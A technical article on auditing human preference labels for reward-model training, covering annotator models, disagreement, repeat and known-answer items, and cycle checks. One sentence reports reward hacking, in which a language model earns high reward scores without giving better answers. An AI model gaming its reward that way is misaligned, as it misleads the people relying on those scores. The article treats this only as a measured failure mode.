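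The model can also correct for annotators' habits. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that a biased annotator may agree poorly with others and still provide useful information. If an annotator picks the first response 95% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse, their vote for the first response multiplies the odds that it is better by only 1.9, but their vote for the second multiplies the odds that the second is better by 10. An annotator whose votes don't depend on the true label has no influence on the result.

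### Where the model fails

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every comparison has one true label. It also assumes, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, that annotators' votes are independent once that label is fixed. Preference data can violate both assumptions.

Suppose the two weaker annotators in the example always pick the longer response, which is the better one 60% of the time. They then always agree with each other, and each still agrees with the best annotator 58% of the time. The model fits these figures perfectly by giving the two of them an accuracy of 100% and the best annotator an accuracy of 58%. Because the two share the same error, more data from the same three people would only reduce the model's uncertainty about these wrong estimates.

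A consistent minority causes a similar failure. Suppose most annotators prefer long answers, a few prefer short ones, and length decides half of all comparisons. A careful annotator who prefers short answers matches the majority only on the other half, so the model estimates their accuracy at about 50%, the same as for someone who labels at random. It then gives no weight to any of their labels, including correct ones on factual questions. A manager can tell the two annotators apart by checking where they disagree with the majority. The careful annotator disagrees only on pairs whose answers differ in length, while the random one disagrees on every kind of comparison and often contradicts their own earlier labels.

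*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested this failure in simulations. The researchers created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. On some items the two groups held opposite opinions. As the share of such items rose, Dawid-Skene, majority voting and three related methods still recovered the majority's opinion but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. The researchers' own method, also called NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group and recovered both opinions much better. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a relative of Dawid-Skene. The simulation favours NUTMEG, however, because both assume that annotators belong to known groups whose members all agree unless they are careless.

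Another extension, GLAD, allows some items to be harder than others. It sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the item's easiness. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1, but only 60% of the time when β = 0.2. Dissent on a hard comparison therefore counts less against an annotator. But GLAD still assumes that every item has a right answer, so when annotators split evenly over a matter of taste, it treats the item as very difficult.

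### Where disagreement comes from

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has about 12,000, and three to five annotators rated both responses in each comparison. They counted a comparison as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

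The researchers read 100 contested comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, several of which can apply to the same comparison. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new comparisons from each dataset, agreeing with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
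| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their method can't fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the text of the responses without asking the annotators. Their table has no row for careless labels, and its last row covers only errors by the AI. If an annotator chose at random between two responses of different lengths, they would probably classify any resulting disagreement as one about length. The table does show that most contested comparisons contain something that careful people could disagree about.

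*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) has a similar weakness. An expert judged whether minority labels in two text-classification datasets were valid opinions or noise, and found most valid. But a label counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it. Wu's experiment, in which participants defended choices they had never made, suggests this test is easy to pass.

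Disagreement may also depend on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset in two formats. In one, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and marked how much better it was. The same two students labelled each comparison in both formats, at different times. The instructions left "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretations.

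Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, so neither format was clearly more reliable. But the two formats produced strong disagreement on mostly different comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between these two sets of comparisons was 0.25, compared with 0.1 to 0.15 for random sets of the same size. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the comparison itself.

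Inconsistency could explain much of this result. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, students matched their own choices in the other format 60% of the time, and two different students choosing in the same format matched 59% of the time. If individual labels are that unstable, repeating the same format might also change which comparisons show strong disagreement. The study didn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. Either way, a single split vote is weak evidence that a comparison is contested.

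A forced choice can also exaggerate disagreement between people who find both responses acceptable. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on local issues. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response acceptable or not. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers to when Malaysia became independent, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. On 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A project that keeps only the most popular response would discard the other accepted ones.

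The 79% reflects how often participants accepted responses, and does not show that they agreed about particular ones. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. People can also accept two responses and still clearly prefer one. The study does show that asking about acceptability captures information that a forced choice leaves out, since participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time.

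### What to do with a contested comparison

The most common way to handle disagreement is to keep the majority label. This works well against random mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. But it works much less well on matters of taste. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three annotators will favour A only 65% of the time, and the dataset will record the result the same way as a unanimous vote.

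Reward models trained on majority labels do not learn which comparisons are contested. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' rewards could identify contested comparisons, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual label. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each response scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and most of them were about as accurate as standard models on ordinary preferences.

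Critics also object that majority voting erases minority views. If the same 20% of annotators lose every vote, the model learns nothing from them on the issues where they differ. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three ratings per response. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

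| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of responses, and keeping every rating gives roughly three times as many training examples as keeping one per response. Comparing averages with majorities is fairer, because both give at most one rating per response, and averaging still did clearly better. But an average on a five-point scale also records how strongly people felt, which a vote between two responses cannot do. Lower toxicity is also only one measure of a good model, and it doesn't show whether the model represents minority views.

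The case for majority voting is that training needs a usable signal, and keeping every label also keeps every mistake. Some evidence supports this. When Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different groups judge politeness, even majority voting gave better results than training on all the raw labels. But NUTMEG gave the best results, so a usable signal doesn't have to come from a majority vote. On offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others.

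One alternative is to train on the proportion of annotators who chose each response. If c is the share who preferred A, the loss is

−c·log σ(gap) − (1 − c)·log(1 − σ(gap))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. With a vote of three to one, c is 0.75 and the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10. A majority label sets c to 1, and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two. On RewardBench, majority labels gave higher accuracy with MultiPref data (75.9% against 71.7%), while proportions did better with HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset (79.4% against 77.7%). The clearest difference appeared when they trained a language model against reward models built from MultiPref. The majority-label version soon led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers,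 and the version trained on proportions held up better.

Proportions require several labels per comparison, and a few labels give only a rough estimate. If 75% of people prefer A, four annotators will all choose A 32% of the time. Proportions also don't separate carelessness from sincere disagreement, and a small score gap could mean that everyone slightly prefers A or that two groups have strong opposite preferences. Using proportions doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will reflect the minority's preference either. If 60% of people prefer A, the ideal score gap is 0.41, but training that seeks the highest score will still favour A.

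Annotator-specific models record who holds which view. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, so it does not need demographic information. A developer can then see what each group prefers and decide later how to weigh those preferences. However, this approach needs a lot of data. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover, with 92% accuracy, the opinions of a group making up 30% of annotators, but a group of 10% needed more than 15. People in the same demographic group also often disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning. And unless the product adapts to its users, somebody still has to choose one answer for everyone.

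When the task is ambiguous, the remedy is to rewrite the instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends guidelines for each policy where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For the necklace prompt, the company could instruct annotators to prefer a short answer unless the user asks for detail. Annotators would then agree more often, but partly because the company had made the choice for them. Those who like long answers would still like them, but the labels would no longer show it. Old labels would also follow a different rule from new ones.

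The last option is to remove labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only those that are logically inconsistent and keeps differences of degree, such as whether the worse response is "normal" or "bad". This rule is cautious, but it doesn't settle what to do when sincere annotators prefer opposite responses. Removing every contested comparison would discard 39% of MultiPref, much of it about style and refusals, where a model may most need guidance. Collecting more labels first may not resolve these disagreements. When Dsouza and Kovatchev combined the labels from both formats, the comparisons with strong disagreement still showed no consensus.

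The case for removing contested comparisons is stronger in test sets, where they can penalise a model for a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge declared a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref comparisons, about as often as when annotators agreed. They then examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a public benchmark. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. A model trained to refuse whenever some users would consider a request unsafe would lose points on all 21.

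A project can later change how it treats contested comparisons only if it stores each annotator's label separately. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues needed the individual labels for their study, and the datasets' creators helped them release those labels.

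## Checking consistency with repeated, known-answer and linked comparisons

A project that stores each annotator's labels separately can also check annotators individually. Low agreement with colleagues can reflect either carelessness or unusual tastes, so a manager can instead test whether an annotator answers a repeated comparison the same way, gets obvious comparisons right, and avoids contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

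### Expert audits and repeat items

The usual check is an expert audit, in which a manager or senior annotator relabels a sample of someone's comparisons and counts the matches. Liu and colleagues compared audits with repeat items, which the same annotator labels twice. They analysed both using a model in which an annotator attends to a share η of comparisons and picks either option with equal probability on the rest.

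In an audit, the expected match rate is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clearly and how similarly the annotator and the expert judge when both pay attention. For a single comparison, c = 4(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5), where p is the probability that an attentive annotator prefers the first response and q is the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.9, c is 0.64. If both are 0.7, it is only 0.16, and if the two people lean in opposite directions, it is negative. On close pairs c is near zero, so the match rate stays near 50% however hard the annotator works.

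For repeat items, the expected match rate is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ stands for honest wavering. An attentive annotator contradicts their earlier label with probability δ/2. Nobody else's taste enters this formula, which is its main attraction for preference data. Repeat items also need only one annotator, whereas Dawid and Skene's method needs several.

Suppose a manager wants to distinguish an annotator who attends to everything (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons (η = 0.8). If c is 0.3, the expert matches the first annotator 65% of the time and the second 62% of the time. If δ is 0.1, the annotators match their own earlier labels 95% and 86% of the time. The number of items needed is

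n = [(1.645·√(r₀(1 − r₀)) + 0.842·√(r₁(1 − r₁))) / (r₁ − r₀)]²

where r₀ is the match rate at η = 0.8 and r₁ is the match rate at η = 1. The constants give the less attentive annotator a 5% chance of passing and the fully attentive one an 80% chance. The audit needs about 1,600 items and the repeat check about 70.

This test still fails one fully attentive annotator in five, so a failure should lead to a review of the annotator's work rather than dismissal. Lowering that risk to one in twenty takes about 107 repeat items.

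Liu and colleagues also used real data to estimate how many items an audit needs. They used preference models or existing figures to estimate what share of people would prefer each response in four datasets, then calculated the lowest error rate that any audit could achieve. For PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, judging one annotator reliably took between 100 and 500 items. Skywork needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These are best-case figures because the calculation assumes the auditor knows the true share of people who prefer each response. A real expert supplies only one label per comparison, which is partly why the worked example needs 1,600 items.

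In their example, an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week. A company that could afford to have experts check several hundred of those could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but their labels would also need checking.

### How much careful annotators waver

The advantage of repeat items depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues consider a small δ reasonable for a fully attentive annotator, but they did not measure it. A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that wavering can be large. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

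If all ten were fully attentive, δ would be 0.64. The table shows how quickly the repeat check loses power as careful annotators become less consistent.

| Match rate at η = 1 | δ | Match rate at η = 0.8 | Repeat items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.10 | 86% | 70 |
| 85% | 0.30 | 78% | 200 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 70% | 500 |
| 68% | 0.64 | 64.4% | 1,100 |

The 68% figure probably overstates how much people genuinely waver. Some participants may have been careless, and the scale included "about the same", so a change from a slight preference to a tie counted as a mismatch. The sample was also small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points. But the participants were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had chosen pairs that differed substantially. Annotators judging two similar answers to a stranger's question could easily waver as much.

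Participants repeated 74% of their "much better" choices but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. This 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it is weak evidence that strong preferences are steadier, though the idea is plausible. Because of the difference, the researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgements.

Repeat items outperform expert audits as long as 1 − δ is greater than c. With c at 0.3, this holds if careful annotators contradict themselves less than 35% of the time. Both quantities tend to fall when pairs are close, because annotators then contradict themselves and disagree with experts more often. Repeat items will therefore often keep an advantage, but it may be much smaller than the difference between 70 items and 1,600.

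A manager should measure δ before setting a pass mark. One way is to give repeat items to a few people known to be careful and compare everyone else with them. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar calibration using items with obvious differences in quality. But people waver less on obvious items than on ordinary ones, so the calibration items should be as difficult as the rest of the work.

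### Spacing, memory and fixed habits

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% gives each annotator 100 repeat items, which adds 500 labels and $250 to the $5,000 budget.

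They also say that 15 to 20 repeat items are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably. That is enough to catch someone who always guesses, since with a pass mark of 15 matches out of 20, a guesser passes only 2% of the time and an attentive annotator with δ = 0.1 almost always passes. But it is too few to detect partial inattention, because someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons would match on at least 18 of the 20 about 45% of the time. And if careful annotators match themselves only 68% of the time, about two thirds of them would score below 15.

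Annotators may also remember their earlier answers. Suppose the annotator with η = 0.8 recognises half the repeat items and gives them the same labels as before. Their match rate rises from 86% to 93%, and a manager who uses the formula without allowing for memory will estimate η at 0.96. The fully attentive annotator's rate rises to 97.5%, so the difference between the two rates halves and the check needs about 150 items instead of 70. Waiting longer before repeating an item reduces this problem, but it also gives people time to change their minds for good reasons, such as new instructions.

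The formula also assumes that an annotator who attends to a comparison the first time attends to it the second time. If attention is independent on each occasion, someone with η = 0.8 attends both times only 64% of the time. Their match rate is then 79% instead of 86%, and the manager will estimate η at 0.64. This makes the annotator look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of memory.

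Fixed habits are harder to detect. An annotator who always clicks the first response matches their own labels every time if both showings have the same order. If the order is swapped, they pick a different response every time, which exposes the habit. With δ = 0.1, an annotator who attends to 80% of comparisons and clicks the first response on the rest matches themselves on 96% of repeat items in the original order, slightly more often than a fully attentive annotator, but on only 76% in the swapped order. An annotator who instead guesses at random on the remaining 20% matches themselves on 86% in either order, so the manager can separate the two behaviors by using both orders in equal numbers.

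*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used swapped repeats in a related task where annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient standard, because ratings by two different annotators were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time.

Swapping the order does not detect a habit based on the text itself. Someone who always picks the longer response will pass any number of repeat items in either order. So will an annotator who always believes the same confident factual error, or who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" when the company means "quick to use". Ghafouri and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. Paying annotators for consistency could even make the problem worse, because the easiest way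 to be consistent is to follow a simple rule such as choosing the longer response.

### Choosing, hiding and retiring known-answer items

Known-answer items can catch some of these fixed habits because their labels do not depend on the annotator. In the attention model, they work like an expert audit with c close to 1. If attentive annotators get such items right 98% of the time, an annotator with η = 0.8 will get 88% right. About 45 items are then enough for the same test.

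The difficulty is finding comparisons with certain answers in a task where most have none. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend items that have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work. Their method has three steps:

1. A reward model estimates the probability P that people would prefer the first response in each unlabelled comparison.
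2. The manager ranks the comparisons by certainty, defined as 2 × |0.5 − P|, and takes those at the top.
3. Human experts check these candidates and remove any that are doubtful.

For most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model matched the existing label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. The third step matters because several items in every hundred could still be doubtful, and an annotator who loses a bonus over a wrong "known" answer has good reason to stop trying.

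Drawing the items from the project's own pool also helps to hide them. An annotator who can recognise a check can answer the checks carefully and guess on everything else. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were checks, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both checks right. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary-looking comparisons with clear answers, while for the other 45, the same comparisons included an added sentence telling them which response to select.

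| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed both checks | Accuracy, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking checks are better at identifying good annotators. The result is in that direction, but the 4.1-point difference is small for an experiment of this size. Even if half of each group had failed, the margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points. Two checks are also weak evidence about an individual annotator. Someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons passes both 78% of the time, and someone who guesses on all of them passes both 25% of the time.

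Because known-answer items need certain answers, they show whether someone reads the responses but not how well that person judges close pairs, which make up most of the work in a mature project. And if a reward model selects the items, annotators who share its biases will pass. If the model favours long answers, the longer response will win in most of its high-confidence pairs, so an annotator who always picks the longer one will do well. Experts can prevent this by making the shorter response the right answer in about half the items. If the software allows ties, a pair of identical responses is another simple check, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used such pairs in its similarity task.

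Known-answer items become less useful over time because annotators remember them and may share the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a set of a few tens to a hundred, and cite a 2018 study by Checco and colleagues of how annotators can attack small sets. If 5% of an annotator's 1,000 weekly comparisons are known-answer items, the annotator will have seen all the items in a set of 100 after two weeks. The manager can retire an item once an annotator has seen it, or for everyone when answer times on it suddenly drop. The manager should also retire an item that reliable annotators keep failing, because its answer may be wrong or may depend on an instruction that has changed. An anchor set has to stay fixed to reveal drift, so its comparisons need to be separate from the known-answer items.

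Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 method by Oleson and colleagues that creates new known-answer items by altering records whose labels are already known. People decide which alterations to make. In a preference dataset, someone could copy a good response and insert a factual error into the copy. The original is then clearly better, and annotators can't identify it by length or style.

A company can use either kind of check to set pay, by giving a bonus to everyone who passes or by paying in proportion to the score. Either way, pay depends partly on luck, so the company has to compensate annotators for the risk and gets less for its money than if it could observe their attention directly. Liu and colleagues found that this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of checked items, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus. Checking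 four times as many items therefore cuts the loss to a quarter with proportional pay, and to a little under half with a bonus.

The bonus does worse because, as the test becomes more accurate, annotators can reduce their effort to just above the pass mark with little risk of failing. However, a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much effort annotators make. Both results come from a mathematical model in which annotators choose the most profitable level of effort, and real people may respond to pay differently.

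### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

The most widely used public preference datasets have almost no repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two datasets of ratings. PRISM contains people's scores of AI responses on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is. All the PluriHarms annotators were based in the United States and worked in English, according to the paper that introduced the dataset (*PluriHarms*, 2026).

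Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within annotators. By this measure, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few bad annotators.

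These figures do not show how often people contradict themselves on the same comparison, because similar prompts, or different responses to the same prompt, can deserve different scores. The PRISM researchers began a closer analysis with 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings, but only 65 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have noticed a real difference between the responses.

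The PluriHarms figure is based on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school holds. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers had expected.

The three pairs they judged equivalent are better evidence. On these, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But even those two prompts may not have been equivalent, since their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. One mentioned "ignoring alarms", which may have sounded more dangerous.

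The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
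| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the question when people construct their preferences on the spot, fixing the task when it confuses people, and training on genuine preferences. The distinction is useful, but the evidence for the proportions is weak because the researchers inferred the types from the content without asking the annotators. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the table does not show how common each type is overall.

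Someone's scores can also change when their preference doesn't. If they score two responses 87 and 70 one day and 54 and 40 the next, they have become stricter but still prefer the same response. Comparisons avoid this problem, so they may be steadier than ratings, although the 68% match rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a reason for caution.

The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To identify these annotators, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that someone's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. This method did not use repeated or even similar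 prompts.

This ratio can penalise careful judgement. Suppose a theme contains a mild, a moderate and a severe prompt. An annotator who scores them 20, 50 and 90 varies more within the theme than one who scores all three 90, but may have read them more closely. The filter also tends to remove lenient annotators. People with higher ratios gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65, and the more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But the lenient annotators may sincerely have seen less harm, and removing them would make the majority stricter even if everyone had been perfectly consistent.

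The reported effects also look too large. If the two halves differ by 13.2 points and are equal in size, removing one moves the average by only 6.6 points. To count reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote. The majority changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the first filter changed about 11% of them. The reported 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

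### Contradictions between records

Some checks need no extra labels, because a program can search the existing records for contradictions. The simplest check looks for identical pairs with opposite labels. The program removes differences in spacing, puts the two responses in a standard order and searches for exact matches. If both records go into training, their combined loss, −log σ(gap) − log σ(−gap), is lowest when the reward gap is zero, so the model learns to give both responses the same reward.

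The next step depends on who gave the opposite labels. If one annotator gave both, they count as a failed repeat item, and may be a slip if they came minutes apart. If they came from two annotators, they are ordinary disagreement, and deleting both would discard evidence that the comparison is contested. If many contradictions come from a single delivery, the cause may be software that recorded labels by screen position but didn't preserve which response was on the left.

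A program can also count how often each annotator picks the first response. If the software shuffles the order, someone who judges only the text will pick the first response about 500 times in 1,000, give or take 31. Someone who clicks it regardless of the text on a fifth of comparisons, and judges the rest by the text, will pick it about 600 times. This count can detect the habit without repeat items, but it cannot show which labels are wrong.

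Some projects ask annotators for a written reason, and a program or a reviewer can check whether it supports the label. If an annotator wrote that response B was better because it was more accurate, but the label is A, they probably clicked the wrong button or confused the two responses. A match is much weaker evidence that the label is right, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed.

If annotators also score each response, the program can check that the preferred response has the higher score. A mismatch is not always a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 finding that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number. Choosing and scoring can draw attention to different qualities, so a reviewer should ask which quality matters for the project before correcting either label.

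### Cycles

Labels can contradict each other even when no pair appears twice. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three labels. Statisticians call this a circular triad, and Kendall and Babington Smith developed a way to count such triads as a test of a judge's reliability. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the formula for n responses when the annotator has compared every pair:

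circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Here s is the number of comparisons a response won, and the sum runs over all responses. The first term counts every group of three responses. The second subtracts the groups in which one response beat both others, because those contain no cycle.

Suppose an annotator's true ranking of four responses is A, B, C, D, and one of the six labels is wrong. If C beats A by mistake, then A, B and C have two wins each and D has none. There are four groups of three, so the number of circular triads is 4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1. The coefficient of consistency, written ζ, compares this count with the largest possible one:

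ζ = 1 − circular triads / maximum

The maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n, which gives 2 for four responses.

| Wrong label | Wins for A, B, C, D | Circular triads | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B beats A | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C beats A | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D beats A | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The check cannot detect an isolated mistake between neighbours in the ranking, because the mistake only produces a different consistent ranking. It is therefore best at finding mistakes on clear pairs. One group of four is also weak evidence about an annotator, since random labels contain no cycle 37.5% of the time and give an average ζ of 0.5. A manager therefore needs results from many groups.

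Annotators who are honestly unsure can also produce cycles. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose A over C 84% of the time, and the three labels would form a cycle in 15% of cases, compared with 25% for an annotator who guesses. As with repeat items, the manager needs to know how often careful people produce cycles on the same kind of material.

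Ties complicate the count of inconsistent triads. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that allowing ties raises the maximum among four items from 2 to 4. An annotator might call A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. These answers are strictly inconsistent, but they may be sincere if the differences between A and B and between B and C were too small to notice.

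Most preference datasets cannot use this check because they have only two responses per prompt. A project has to plan for it by sampling three or more responses for some prompts and sending every pair to the same annotator at different times. Asking annotators for a full ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, does not work because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

However, the annotator does not have to label every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show that the share of circular triads among fully labelled groups of three is an unbiased estimate of the share among all groups. Ten responses form 120 groups of three. If the annotator labels a random half of the pairs, about 15 of those groups will be complete. If one of the 15 is circular, the estimated number of circular triads among all 120 groups is 8. The maximum possible is 40, so the estimate of ζ is 1 − 8/40 = 0.8.

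Cycles and repeat items measure different things. An annotator who follows a new ranking each day will produce no cycles within a day but will fail repeat items the next day. Pokharel and colleagues found a similar split when three language models compared homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama always had the fewest cycles relative to its number of comparisons, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. An annotator who always prefers the longer response would pass both checks, and Pokharel and colleagues also warn that neither measure can detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

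The cycle check also applies only to labels from one person. Suppose three annotators each have a consistent ranking.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If annotators X and Z prefer response A to B, X and Y prefer B to C, and Y and Z prefer C to A, each preference has a two-to-one majority. The same cycle can appear when each pair gets only one label, if X labels A against B, Y labels B against C and Z labels C against A. A program that searched the pooled data for cycles would flag all three labels as suspect, but a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of them. A reward model cannot represent the cycle because it gives each response a single score. Trained on these three labels alone, it would score A, B and C equally.

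## Using models to find suspect labels

Repeat items, known-answer items and cycles measure how reliable annotators are, but they seldom show which labels are wrong. Most comparisons in a large dataset have only one human label, so there is no second one to check it against. A model can cheaply label every comparison again, and a human label becomes suspect when the model's label contradicts it.

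### Reward gaps, committees and LLM judges

The reward-gap method comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) and has three steps:

1. Train several reward models on the dataset, identical except for their random starting points.
2. Calculate each model's reward gap for every comparison and take the average.
3. Rank the comparisons by average gap and flag those at the bottom.

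*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) averaged the gaps from eight models and flagged the lowest 10% to 40% of comparisons. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in any one training run. If all eight gaps for a comparison lie between −2.6 and −1.8, the models consistently contradict the label. If they range from −2 to 2, the models disagree about which response is better. Averaging cannot remove an error that all eight models learned from the same labels.

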